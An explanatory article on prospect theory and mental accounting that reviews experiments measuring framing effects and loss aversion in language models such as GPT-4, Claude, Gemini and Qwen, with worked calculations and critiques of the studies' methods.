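# Mental accounting and reference points in the economic reasoning of language models

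## Prospect theory, mental accounting and how language models are trained

Mental accounting is the habit of sorting money into separate categories, such as rent, holidays or winnings, and judging each category on its own. A reference point is the level against which a person judges an outcome as a gain or a loss, such as last year's salary or the price they paid for a share. Both ideas belong to behavioural economics, which studies how people actually choose, and rest on decades of experiments with people. Since the early 2020s, researchers have asked large language models many of the questions from these experiments. These models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they produce text by predicting what comes next.

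People now let language models make some of their economic decisions. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) describes software agents that compare products and buy them for users, and cites a McKinsey estimate that such agents could handle $3 trillion to $5 trillion of commerce worldwide by 2030. If an agent weighs losses the way people do, its purchases will reflect that, whether or not the user wanted it.

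### Expected utility and the value function

Suppose a coin flip wins $150 on heads and loses $100 on tails. Its expected value is the sum of the payoffs, each multiplied by its probability: 0.5 × $150 − 0.5 × $100 = $25. Someone who took the flip hundreds of times would gain about $25 per flip on average.

Expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice, goes one step further. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its modern form in 1944. Each final outcome x gets a utility u(x), a number for how good that outcome is for the chooser, and the chooser takes the option with the highest probability-weighted sum:

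EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The outcomes here are usually levels of total wealth. An extra dollar tends to matter less to a rich person than to a poor one, so the utility function u flattens as wealth grows, which makes people cautious about gambles.

But it doesn't make them very cautious about small ones. Suppose u is the logarithm of wealth, a common textbook choice. Then a person with wealth w should accept the coin flip whenever (w + 150)(w − 100) is greater than w², which is true for any w above $300. Many people with far more than that would turn it down. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) make the general point in *Advances in Prospect Theory* that the gap between how people treat gains and losses is far too large for differences in wealth to explain.

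Prospect theory is their alternative, which the two psychologists first published in 1979 and revised in 1992. It is a descriptive theory, meaning that it tries to predict what people do, and whether people who choose this way are making a mistake is a separate and contested question. In prospect theory people value changes from a reference point, where expected utility has them value final wealth. The value function has two parts:

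v(x) = x^α for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses (x < 0)

The exponent α captures diminishing sensitivity. When α is below 1, each additional dollar of gain or loss matters less than the one before, so the step from $0 to $100 feels bigger than the step from $1,000 to $1,100. The multiplier λ captures loss aversion. At λ = 1 a loss weighs as much as an equal gain, and at λ = 2 it weighs twice as much.

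To put numbers on these, Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford for three one-hour sessions each. A computer showed a gamble next to a list of seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount in turn, which pinned down how much cash the gamble was worth to them. The median α came out at 0.88 for both gains and losses, and the median λ at 2.25. (Later studies dispute the size of λ.)

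With those parameters, winning $150 has a value of about 82 and losing $100 about −129. Weighting each by one half gives 41 − 65, or about −24, so a person with these parameters declines the flip even though it pays $25 on average.

That sum leaves out probability weighting, another part of the theory. People treat small probabilities as larger than they are, and moderate or large ones as smaller. In the 1992 estimates, a 50% chance counts as roughly 0.42 for a gain and 0.45 for a loss. With these weights, the coin flip still comes to about −24.

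The students also answered the coin-flip question more directly. Facing an even chance of losing $100, they wanted a median prize of $202 before they would play. The fitted curve implies about $250. Since these two measurements of the same 25 people don't quite agree, it seems wise not to rely too heavily on 2.25 as a constant of human nature.

Another result from the same sessions supports the reference point itself, without relying on a fitted curve. The students compared two 50–50 gambles. One either lost $20 or won $50. The other either lost $50 or won a larger prize, which had to be $112 for the students to find the two gambles equally attractive. Tversky and Kahneman then added $70 to each of the three fixed outcomes, which turned the losses into gains. If the students cared only about final wealth, the prize they required should also have risen by about $70, to $182, but it rose only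 to $149. An extra $70 hardly changes anyone's wealth, yet most of the students' caution disappeared once they could no longer lose money.

### Mental accounts

To apply the value function, we must first know which gains and losses to add together. Mental accounting is a theory of how people combine them. The economist Richard Thaler built the first full version in *Mental Accounting and Consumer Choice* (1985), which extends prospect theory's value function to shopping and household budgets.

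A person opens a mental account, perhaps by setting aside $500 for a holiday or buying a share at $40, and labels it ("holiday", "that share"). They then evaluate what happens in the account against its own reference point until they close it by coming home from the trip or selling the share. A mental account need not correspond to a bank account, so the $500 may sit in the same current account as the rent.

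This conflicts with fungibility, the principle that a unit of money is worth the same whatever its source or label. If money is fungible, a household has one budget, and a price rise just makes it slightly poorer overall. *Mental Accounting and Consumer Choice: Evidence from Commodity Price Shocks*, a later study whose title repeats Thaler's, uses household purchase records to show that when petrol prices rise, drivers switch to cheaper, lower-octane petrol more than their loss of income can explain. They behave as though the money came out of a petrol budget that had run short. Because these are real purchases, the artificial setting of a laboratory can't explain the result.

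Where the boundaries of an account fall can reverse a decision, even when the parameters and the bets stay the same. Suppose the loss-averse person from earlier is offered the same coin flip several times. If they open a new account for each flip, each one is worth about −24 and they refuse them all. If they put two flips in one account, the possible totals are +300, +50 and −200, and the pair is worth about −6 (again leaving probability weighting aside), compared with −47 for two separate accounts. With four flips in one account, the combined value is about +9, and they accept.

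### How developers build a language model

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. In an example from *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a model might follow "The study found that" with "participants" at 8%, "women" at 6% and "men" at 5%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. During training, a program hides the next token of a real text, compares it with the model's prediction, and adjusts the model's parameters (millions or billions of numbers) so that the model would have given the real token a slightly higher probability. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens.

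This training produces a base model, which only continues text. Given an instruction, it may add more instructions, as if the first were the opening of a document. Most of the training text comes from the web. Web pages make up about 85% of Dolma, an open training collection of three trillion tokens, and developers add books, computer code and academic papers. The training text therefore includes many accounts of people haggling, regretting purchases and refusing bets, and very likely the articles in which economists describe this behavior.

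Everything after this is post-training, which usually starts with instruction tuning. Developers continue the same next-token training, but on examples that pair an instruction with a good response. According to Barolo, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, was trained on roughly 13,000 such examples written by people. Newer models are often trained on millions, many of them written by other models.

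The next stage is learning from human preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The model writes several answers to one prompt, people rank them, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. Developers then adjust the language model towards answers that score well, usually with a penalty that keeps it close to where it started. Some instead use direct preference optimisation, which works from the comparisons without a reward model. Both methods train the model on which answers people liked better. If raters like financial advice that sounds prudent, this stage will push a model towards sounding prudent, and no step checks how the answers weigh a loss against a gain.

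Reasoning training instead rewards the model for correctly solving mathematics or programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Over time, the model learns to write out long working before it answers. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, the reward can only strengthen attempts that the model already makes some of the time. On that view, reasoning training might make a model calculate expected values much more often, but only if the model already did so occasionally.

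Types of language model don't always differ from one another by exactly one training stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of one family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, including the data for every stage. The last rounds of text prediction deliberately include instructions and worked reasoning, so even the base model isn't a pure sample of ordinary human writing. The family then splits into a conversational version, Instruct, and a reasoning version, Think. But as *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) explains, both are fine-tuned on worked reasoning before the split, and both finish with rewards for checkable answers. "Conversational" here mostly means that the model answers without writing out its working first. *What Broke & Why* notes that developers often skip preference tuning when the goal is reasoning or agent work, whereas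 Olmo 3 Think keeps it.

Outsiders can't check any of this for the best-known commercial models, because companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about their training data. An experimenter who finds that one company's reasoning model chooses differently from its conversational model will rarely know what else differs between the two.

### A model as an experimental subject

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put classic questions from psychology and economics to models instead of human participants, sending the prompts from a program. They sort the answers into rational ones (which follow expected utility and the laws of probability), human-like ones (which match what most people chose in the original experiment) and those that are neither. The third category matters because a model that violates expected utility isn't necessarily behaving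 like a person. There are many ways to violate it, and people favour only a few.

One answer from a model is weak evidence because each token is sampled from the model's probabilities, so researchers send the same prompt many times and record the share of each choice. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave models 35 pairs of lotteries that economists had designed to measure prospect-theory parameters in people. They sampled each pair 256 times, for 8,960 choices per condition. They then fitted λ and the other parameters to bring the theory's predicted shares as close as possible to the observed ones. This method assumes that the more an option's prospect-theory value exceeds the other's, the more often a model picks it.

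These shares mean something different from the percentages in a human study, even though they look the same. If 70 out of 100 people decline the coin flip, those 70 differ in some way from the other 30. But 100 runs of a model all use the same model and prompt, and whether it declines in 70 of them depends on a setting called temperature.

Temperature controls how strongly the program favors the most likely token, and changing it does not alter the model. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the model gives "decline" a probability of 70% and "accept" 30%. It then declines 70% of the time at τ = 1, 84% at τ = 0.5 and 60% at τ = 2. At τ = 0 it declines every time, because the program always takes the most likely answer.

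Researchers don't agree on a temperature setting. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a temperature of 1. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) uses 0 to elicit preferences and 1 to generate behaviour. Some reasoning models accept only their default temperature, as *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports for two OpenAI models. The setting can affect whether a model's answers resemble people's. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeats an operations-management experiment with models, whose answers matched the human findings poorly at the default temperature but matched them at a higher one. This is useful for simulating groups of people, but the extra variety comes from the temperature setting and probably doesn't reflect a range of tastes. Reusens and colleagues collect early evidence that models' choices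 vary less than people's do.

The wording and format of the prompt also affect the results. Models can favour whichever option comes first, so careful experimenters rotate the order. Base models can't take questions in the usual form, so *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* gives its base model prompts that break off mid-sentence, and the continuation supplies the choice. The other models get ordinary questions. Any comparison between a base model and its conversational version therefore also compares two prompts. Taking more samples doesn't solve this, because it only measures more precisely how one model responds to one wording.

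A model has no money to lose. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tests whether models respond to an offer of payment for each correct answer, but the offer exists only as words in the prompt. Human studies often use imaginary money too. Tversky and Kahneman paid their students a flat $25 regardless of their choices, and defended this by noting that the main violations of expected utility appear with or without real payment. I don't think that defence carries over to models. A student who imagines losing $100 has lost money before and will have to pay for things next week. For a model, the loss is only a word in a prompt, so any effect it has must come from training.

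That defence doesn't apply well to models. A student who imagines losing $100 has lost money before and has bills to pay. For a model, the loss is only text in a prompt, so any effect it has must come from training.

 

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between the preferences that models express in forced choices and how they behave when they produce longer pieces of work. A model's answers to lottery questions may therefore be a poor guide to what it does with a real budget.

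### What a human-like answer leaves open

A model that declines the coin flip may do so because people in its training text usually decline such bets. It may be reproducing a well-known example, since textbooks and articles have repeated the classic questions for decades. Raters may have preferred cautious answers. Or the network may compute something that works like a value function with λ above 1. All four explanations fit the refusal, but they predict different answers when someone changes the numbers, disguises the question or replaces the lottery with a shopping trip.

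A fitted λ doesn't settle it either, because the fitting procedure returns a number for any set of choices, including incoherent ones. Wang and colleagues fitted a λ of 1.91 for one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which is not far from their human benchmark of 2.63 and would make the model seem human-like if λ were the only result reported. But prospect theory described the model's choices badly. The predicted shares missed the real ones by about 26 percentage points on average, and the fit was only slightly better than guessing.

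The opposite mistake is also possible, because good choices, like human-like ones, can come from more than one process. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) gave models the same instructions as human participants in gambling and card-sorting tasks, along with a record of their earlier choices and results. As the title indicates, the models chose well but did not learn as people do.

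Experimenters also affect the process they measure. Wang and colleagues switched off reasoning in the open models and told the commercial ones not to calculate expected values, because the original human experiments asked for quick, intuitive answers. This is a fair way to match the human conditions, but it means that their results describe models told not to do the arithmetic, and a user who asks the same model for help with a real bet will usually not have given that instruction.

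## Whether models choose differently when the same outcome is called a gain or a loss

A choice is reference-dependent if it changes when the reference point moves while the final outcomes stay the same. Reference dependence is easy to confuse with risk aversion. A risk-averse person takes a sure $500 over an even chance of $1,000 because they dislike the uncertainty, and expected utility theory can explain this with a utility function that flattens as wealth grows. So a model that turns down a gamble may not be using a reference point. To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs two questions that have the same final outcomes and differ only in the reference point.

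### Two descriptions of the same money

In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky published the best-known pair of questions that describe the same outcomes as gains or as losses. In the gain version, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for sure and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the loss version, the person receives $2,000 and then chooses between losing $500 for sure and a 50% chance of losing $1,000.

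The sure option leaves the person $1,500 richer in both versions (1,000 + 500, or 2,000 − 500). The gamble leaves them either $1,000 or $2,000 richer, with equal odds, in both versions. For someone with wealth w, expected utility therefore makes the same comparison twice:

u(w + 1,500) against ½u(w + 1,000) + ½u(w + 2,000)

A risk-averse person takes the sure option both times, and a person who enjoys risk gambles both times. Someone who cares only about expected value finds the options equally good, since each is worth $1,500 on average.

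Most people don't answer consistently. In the 1979 results, as the trade magazine Financial Advisor reports them, 84% took the sure gain, but 69% of those who saw the loss version gambled. Different people answered the two versions, but if the groups were alike, at least 53% of people would have switched had they answered both. That minimum assumes that all of the 31% who accepted the sure loss would also have taken the sure gain, which leaves 53 of the 84 points.

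Prospect theory explains the switch by assuming that people treat the windfall as already theirs and measure gains and losses from that point. With α = 0.88, the sure gain of $500 has a value of about 237. The gamble has half the value of $1,000, or about 218, so people prefer the sure gain. In the loss version, both values become negative and are multiplied by λ. At λ = 2.25, the sure loss has a value of −534 and the gamble −491, so people prefer the gamble.

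The gamble would have the higher value at any positive loss-aversion coefficient λ, including λ = 1, because λ multiplies the values of both options. The pair therefore tests for a reference point and diminishing sensitivity, but not for loss aversion, even though half of it is about losing money.

### GPT-4 and its contemporaries

Bini and colleagues gave twelve models this pair as one of sixteen classic questions. Six concern preferences. Three of those come from prospect theory, and the other three test narrow framing (judging one gamble apart from the rest), dislike of unknown odds, and impatience about delays that start now. The remaining ten questions concern beliefs, such as whether a run of heads makes tails more likely, and have correct answers that follow from probability or logic.

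The researchers tested a leading model, a smaller version and a predecessor from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They asked every question 100 times at a temperature of 0.5.

On the $1,000 and $2,000 pair, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro took the sure option when the outcome was called a gain and gambled when it was called a loss, in all 100 runs. Llama 3 70B took the sure option in both cases in every run. So three of the four leading models reproduced the majority human pattern, and did so more uniformly than any group of people does.

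Both versions appeared in one prompt, with an instruction to treat them as separate. The switch is more striking because the model could compare the final amounts, which matched. But presenting two famous questions together, in wording close to the original, also makes them easier to recognise.

The researchers counted a model as rational only if it chose the sure option in both versions, but a risk-loving expected-utility maximiser would gamble in both. A chooser who cares only about expected value could pick either option in each version without making a mistake, because the options have the same expected value.

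Across the whole battery, preferences and beliefs moved in opposite directions:

- On preferences, newer models were more human-like. Claude 2 mostly gave the human answer on one question out of six and Claude 3 Opus on four. Over all four families, moving from the older to the newer generation raised the share of human-like answers by about 27 percentage points.
- On beliefs, newer models were more often right. Gemini 1.0 Pro mostly gave the rational answer on two questions out of ten, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on all ten. The average rise across the families was about 41 points.

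Size had a similar effect. Larger models gave rational answers roughly 33 points less often on preference questions than smaller models of the same generation, and 24 points more often on belief questions. They also gave more human-like answers on preference questions, but that increase could be due to chance. The size comparison is less reliable than the one between generations because it treats GPT-4o as a small version of GPT-4, and neither model has a published parameter count.

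A forecasting task partly supports the belief result. The researchers showed models a chart of a random series and asked them to predict the next values. When predicting one step ahead, the three large models that could read charts judged fairly accurately how long a shock would persist, while the smaller ones overestimated it, as people do. The large models also overestimated it when predicting five steps ahead.

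It makes some sense that the trend differs between the two kinds of question. Better training can move a model towards the correct answer on a probability puzzle, but a preference question has no correct answer, and Bini and colleagues conjecture that learning from human feedback makes models answer those questions more as people do. All twelve models date from 2022 to 2024, though, and none was a reasoning model. Later results don't continue the trend.

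### New stories with equal expected values

A human-like answer to the 1979 pair may mostly reflect recall. To avoid this, Payne (2025) wrote new scenarios for *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* and tested them on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning.

Every scenario offered three options: half a point for sure, a 50% chance of one point, or a 25% chance of two points. Each had an expected value of half a point. In the gain frame the model could gain these points, and in the loss frame it could usually prevent a loss of the same size. Of the 2,550 decisions, 1,750 came from seven stories and 800 from a purely mathematical version.

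The table gives the share of decisions, pooled over the five models, in which a model took the sure option. Prospect theory predicts a lower share in the loss frame.

| Scenario in Payne's study | Sure option, gain frame | Sure option, loss frame |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% |
| Business merger | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% |
| Maritime crisis | 54.6% | 24.2% |
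| Border dispute | 67.5% | 25.2% |
| Border dispute, in French | 40.0% | 24.8% |
| Trade route | 82.1% | 88.0% |

The frame had a very large effect in the championship scenario. Models nearly always played safe when the game was tied, but chose the riskiest option 85.6% of the time when their team was behind. In the merger scenario, the frame made almost no difference overall, although GPT-4o and Claude with reasoning became slightly more cautious under the loss wording. In the career scenario, all five models did the opposite of what prospect theory predicts. In the confrontations over territory, choices shifted in the predicted direction, but mostly from the sure option to the middle one. The models chose the riskiest option only once in the English-language crises.

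Payne concludes that the models have absorbed human habits of judgment from language, and that the setting determines which habit appears. The variation between scenarios is evidence against the simple explanation that the models had memorised a rule such as "gamble more when losing", because such a rule should have applied to careers too.

Most of these frames change the situation as well as the wording. In the gain frame of the championship scenario, the score is level with two minutes left. Taken literally, a guaranteed half-point lead wins the title, while the all-out attack produces a lead only one time in four. In the loss frame, the team is 15 points behind and the best listed result is to stop the opponent from adding two more, so none of the payoffs changes who wins.

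That leaves only the verbal description, in which the riskiest option is an all-out offensive. Real teams try this when they are far behind and short of time, and GPT-4o's explanation followed the same logic, describing the attack as "the only realistic chance to significantly impact the score". A coach who cared only about winning the title, and not about gains and losses as such, would make the same switch, so the largest effect in the study is poor evidence for prospect theory.

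The other stories have milder versions of the same problem. In the loss frame of the career scenario, the person's industry is shrinking and laying people off, and the sure option is a guaranteed job in a stable field. That job is worth more to someone who may be laid off than to someone with a secure position and good prospects, so the "reversed" effect may just be sensible advice. In the loss frame of the border dispute, a neighbour has occupied the country's territory, while the gain frame presents the same incursion as an opportunity to expand. One can think force is more justified in the first case for reasons unrelated to a value function.

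*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) describes a test of high-stakes advice that pairs statements such as "80% chance of success" and "20% chance of not succeeding". Both give the same odds of the same result, so any change in the advice comes from the wording.

### The mathematical version

The remaining 800 decisions in Payne's study used no stories. GPT-4o and o3 received a problem written in symbols, with the same three options as before. The starting state was either below the reference level (the loss frame) or at it (the gain frame). When the prompt allowed a tie, o3 called the options equal in all 200 runs and GPT-4o did so in 196 of 200. When the prompt required a choice, both models took the sure option in every valid run, whatever the starting state.

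Payne reads this as proof that the bias comes from the language of the scenarios. But the symbolic problem also requires the models to be risk-neutral, because it defines the value of a change as equal to its size, V(Δ) = Δ, and the task is to choose the option with the highest expected value. Under those rules, a tie is the only correct answer and any framing effect would be an arithmetic error, so the runs show that both models could calculate the expected values.

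The forced choices are somewhat more informative, since the formula doesn't determine which option to choose when two are tied. Both models chose the certain option, even when they started below the reference level. This is consistent with expected utility, which allows a preference for safety with no visible reference point. The evidence would be more convincing if the prompt had not specified the value function.

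### Reasoning models and expected value

In Payne's stories, reasoning didn't seem to help. The swing in the championship scenario was about as large for o3 and for Claude with reasoning as for the other models. A larger study from the following year found a sharp divide. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people in the United States, all choosing between the same pairs of gambles. (Six of the 20 are intermediate training stages of Olmo 3, so the number of finished models is 14.)

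The researchers used three basic pairs of options: an 80% chance of $5,000 or a sure $3,500; a 33% chance of $100 or a 34% chance of $96; and a 10% chance of $7 or a 20% chance of $4. They presented each pair in a gain frame and a loss frame, and varied the order of the options and the kind of explanation they asked for. They sent each resulting prompt ten times at a temperature of 1.

Ge and colleagues then measured the correlation between each model's choices and those that maximise expected value. It was between 0.86 and 1 for the leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, below 0.5 for the conversational models, and only 0.14 for people. None of these models resembled people much, and the closest was Claude Haiku 4.5, with a correlation of 0.42. A comparison of matched pairs of open models suggests that training in mathematical reasoning is the main source of the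 difference between reasoning and conversational models.

The low figure for people is based on gambles the researchers chose, on which people tend to depart from expected value. In one pair, the "correct" option is better by only 36 cents, so someone who gets it wrong loses very little, but the correlation doesn't take the stakes into account.

On framing, the study reports that reasoning models were nearly insensitive to it, while conversational models were more sensitive than people. This depends on a particular definition. If p is the share of runs that choose a given option, the score is:

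frame consistency = 1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

A model scores 1 when its choices in the loss frame are the exact reverse of its choices in the gain frame. An expected-value maximiser would reverse its choices because the loss frame turns each prize into a loss of the same size. For example, it would choose an 80% chance of winning $5,000, worth $4,000 on average, over a sure $3,500. In the loss frame, it would choose the sure loss of $3,500 because an 80% chance of losing $5,000 is an average loss of $4,000.

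Winning $3,500 and losing $3,500 are different outcomes, however, and no windfall makes up the difference, as it does in the 1979 pair. The score therefore doesn't measure reference dependence, and it gives odd results for several kinds of chooser:

- The typical person of prospect theory, using the median parameters from 1992 and including probability weighting, takes the sure $3,500 and gambles on the loss. This is the opposite of the expected-value maximiser in both frames, and it also scores a perfect 1 on this pair.
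- A sufficiently risk-averse person takes the sure option in both frames. Expected utility has no objection, but the score is 0.
- A group that splits evenly in both frames scores 1, even if its members are guessing.

The last case probably overstates how well people do. The researchers treated all 360 participants as a single chooser, so disagreements between individuals pull the shares towards one half, where the score is high. In their fitted model, people's choices between losses are close to random, though the margin of error is very wide. A conversational model that nearly always chooses the certain option, or the one listed first, would score badly for reasons unrelated to gains and losses, and conversational models did react strongly to the order of the options. This weakens the claim that they are more sensitive to framing than people are.

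The result for reasoning models is better supported, because the correlations also point to it. A chooser who maximises expected value doesn't need a reference point. This may also explain why the choices of Payne's reasoning models could shift so much. In Ge and colleagues' gambles, one option always has the higher expected value, but in Payne's scenarios all three options tie, so a model must choose on some other basis. In one explanation, for a military scenario, o3 correctly calculates the three equal values, then picks the middle option because negotiating would reward the incursion and invite another.

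The options in the 1979 pair also tie, so it is hard to predict from these results how a reasoning model would answer.

### Closer tests of the wording

Experiments from late 2026 address the original question more directly. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) measures how often models choose a safe option under gain wording and under loss wording, with 120 runs for almost every condition. It also varies how many cards of information are available to the model. With no cards, every model chose the safe option much less often under loss wording. The gap ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick, which chose the safe option in 84% of runs under gain wording and 5% under loss wording.

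With four cards, the gap fell to 4 points for GPT-4.1 and to 10 or less for three other models. Llama 4 Maverick still had a gap of 32 points, and GPT-4o-mini's gap rose from 60 points to 66. For most of these models, the wording mattered most when they had little else to base a choice on, which fits the pattern in Payne's ties.

Counting choices can also hide a framing effect. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) examines one decision model, Jev, which returns a probability for each option as well as a choice. The options were a certain outcome and a gamble with the same expected value. Jev chose the certain outcome in all 500 runs when the options were worded as gains, and in 485 of 500 when they were worded as losses. All 15 exceptions came when the gamble was listed first.

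The loss wording raised the probability that Jev assigned to the gamble by about 34 percentage points. That was rarely enough to switch its choice from the certain option to the gamble, so an experiment that recorded only these choices would show almost no effect. With a slightly better gamble, the same increase might have been enough.

In an edited version of the scenario the shift reversed, with the loss wording lowering the probability of choosing the gamble by about 11 points. If the model had a stable value function, rewriting the story shouldn't change the direction of the effect. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* covers only one model, but the reversal recalls Payne's career scenario, and both suggest that a framing result from one story poorly predicts the result from another.

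### Stated odds and past results

All of these experiments state the odds, but a person or program choosing a supplier or an investment usually has only a record of how each one has done. Psychologists have long known that people choose differently when they learn about a gamble from its results than when they read a description of it. Ge and colleagues tested for something similar in models by replacing the odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. They call the resulting difference the description–history gap.

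When given a list, every leading model moved away from expected value and towards the human answers. The shift was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, more noticeable for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and dramatic for the conversational models. Most of the open models also shifted a great deal, including the ones trained to reason, so reasoning training doesn't reliably prevent the shift. People, by contrast, came closer to expected value when they saw the lists.

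Part of the difference may come from the lists themselves, because a short list can misrepresent the odds. For the option that pays $7 one time in ten, about one in eight lists of 20 payoffs will contain no $7, and a chooser who trusts such a list has good reason to avoid that option. Many models did choose more rationally with 100 payoffs than with 20. The lists were far too short to strain the models' memory, so length alone can't explain the difference.

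Most conversational models chose more in line with expected value when the prompt asked for a one-sentence explanation than when they gave only a letter. Asking for a brief mathematical explanation often worked less well. Ge and colleagues suggest that models without mathematical training respond to such a request by writing more without reasoning better.

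## How much more a loss weighs than a gain in models' choices

To measure λ, the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain, an experimenter needs mixed gambles, in which the same option can win or lose money. The simplest method keeps the possible gain fixed and raises the possible loss until the chooser refuses. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) fixes the gain at $6. If a model accepts a possible loss of $4 but refuses one of $5, λ lies between 6/5 and 6/4, and the paper uses the midpoint, 1.35.

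That calculation treats value as proportional to money. If each further dollar matters less than the one before, λ is instead the ratio raised to the power α. The same refusals then give a smaller λ, about 1.30 when α is 0.88 and 1.11 when α is 0.34. So a λ close to 1 can describe quite different behavior depending on α.

### The first estimates, from GPT-4

*LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) adapted the method that Tversky and Kahneman used on their students. The researchers used 56 gambles, some with gains, some with losses and some with both, and sampled each one 100 times. For each gamble, the prompt stated the expected value, and the model accepted or rejected seven sure amounts in place of the gamble.

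Before fitting anything, Ross and colleagues checked whether each model's answers were consistent. A model that rejects a sure $20, accepts $30 and rejects $40 has no single switching point, so its answers don't show how much it values the gamble. Of nine models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo gave consistent answers more than 80% of the time. The researchers excluded the other seven from the analysis (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1, Gemini 1.0 Pro and four open models).

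Prospect theory's curves closely fitted the two models that passed (R² of 0.99 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect). The paper describes their loss aversion as weaker than people's, though it shows λ only as points on a chart. But Ross (2024), in *Examining LLMs in Economic Settings*, a thesis from May of the same year, reports stronger loss aversion. Because only two models passed and the two summaries are opposite, this work is more useful for its consistency check than for its finding on loss aversion. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, a Qwen model that played a similar game had a λ of 1.54, compared with the usual human figure of 2.25.

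### From a list of lotteries to a value of λ

Wang and colleagues' 35 lottery pairs come from a 2010 study in Vietnam by Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen. Only seven of the pairs include a possible loss, so the estimate of λ depends mostly on those. In each of the seven, both options are coin flips, and the riskier one has a bigger prize and a bigger loss. The last column below gives the λ at which the two options are equally good if value is proportional to money. In the first row, for example, 25 − 4λ equals 30 − 21λ when λ is 5/17, or 0.29.

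| Safer option | Riskier option | λ at which they tie |
|---|---|---|
| win $25 or lose $4 | win $30 or lose $21 | 0.29 |
| win $4 or lose $4 | win $30 or lose $21 | 1.53 |
| win $1 or lose $4 | win $30 or lose $21 | 1.71 |
| win $1 or lose $4 | win $30 or lose $16 | 2.42 |
| win $1 or lose $8 | win $30 or lose $16 | 3.63 |
| win $1 or lose $8 | win $30 or lose $14 | 4.83 |
| win $1 or lose $8 | win $30 or lose $11 | 9.67 |

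Someone with a λ of 2.25 takes the safer option in the first three rows and the riskier one after that. Anyone with a λ between 0.29 and 1.53, including 1, takes the safer option only in the first row. When choices involve no randomness, the list therefore can't distinguish mild loss aversion from none.

Models do waver, and the fitting procedure uses this. It turns the difference in value between the two options into a predicted share of choices, with a logistic rule:

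P(safer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V(safer) − V(riskier)))

The rule predicts a 50% share for the safer option if the values are equal, 73% if the safer option is ahead by 1 unit of value, and 95% if it is ahead by 3 units.

A computer then searches for the values of α, λ and the probability-weighting parameter that make the observed choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Suppose a model took the safer option in 180 of 256 runs of one question. Values that predict a share of 70% make this result far more probable than values that predict 40%. For each set of values, the computer adds up the logarithms of these probabilities over all 35 questions, and it keeps the set with the highest total.

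The search always returns some values, so Wang and colleagues add two checks. One is the average gap between the predicted and observed shares, which they want to be at most 20 percentage points. The other is McFadden's R², which compares the theory with guessing 50–50 every time. It is 0 if the theory does no better than guessing, and they want at least 0.10. McFadden's R² can be low even when the theory predicts well, if the model's choices are split almost evenly. If a model took the safer option in 60% of runs on every question, a theory that predicted exactly 60% would score only 0.03.

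### Seven models on the same list

The human λ from the Vietnamese study is 2.63. These are the results for the models:

| Model | λ | Average gap (points) | McFadden's R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 33.2 | 0.092 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.57 | 15.5 | 0.132 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 | 4.7 | 0.116 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.91 | 25.7 | 0.067 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.21 | 16.1 | 0.225 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 4.00 | 11.5 | 0.206 |
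| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.50 | 13.4 | 0.225 |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B fail both checks. Three estimates of λ, including Llama's, are also suspect because they lie at the edge of the range searched. That range is apparently 0.01 to 4.00, since confidence intervals elsewhere in the study stop at exactly those numbers. An estimate at the edge means either that a value outside the range would fit better or that the choices hardly depend on λ. Taken literally, a λ of 0.01 would mean that a model gives almost no weight to losses.

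Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-5-Mini pass both checks even though their λ is at the edge. The checks cover all 35 questions, so a theory can pass by doing well on the 28 without losses, which don't measure loss aversion. Excluding these two models leaves three usable estimates of λ: 0.57, 1.21 and 1.50. All are below the human figure, and one is below 1.

The confidence intervals don't help much in judging whether the theory is true. Qwen2.5-14B's λ has a narrow 95% interval, 1.80 to 2.01, even though the theory predicts choices barely better than guessing. The researchers got the interval by simulating new choices from the fitted curve and refitting the curve to them, so it shows only how precisely the sampling would estimate λ if the theory were true.

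Choosing by expected value gives a λ of 1, but the prompt forbade the two commercial models to calculate expected values. Gemini's λ of 1.50 therefore describes its choices without that calculation, which would have removed the loss aversion.

### "Likely" in place of a number

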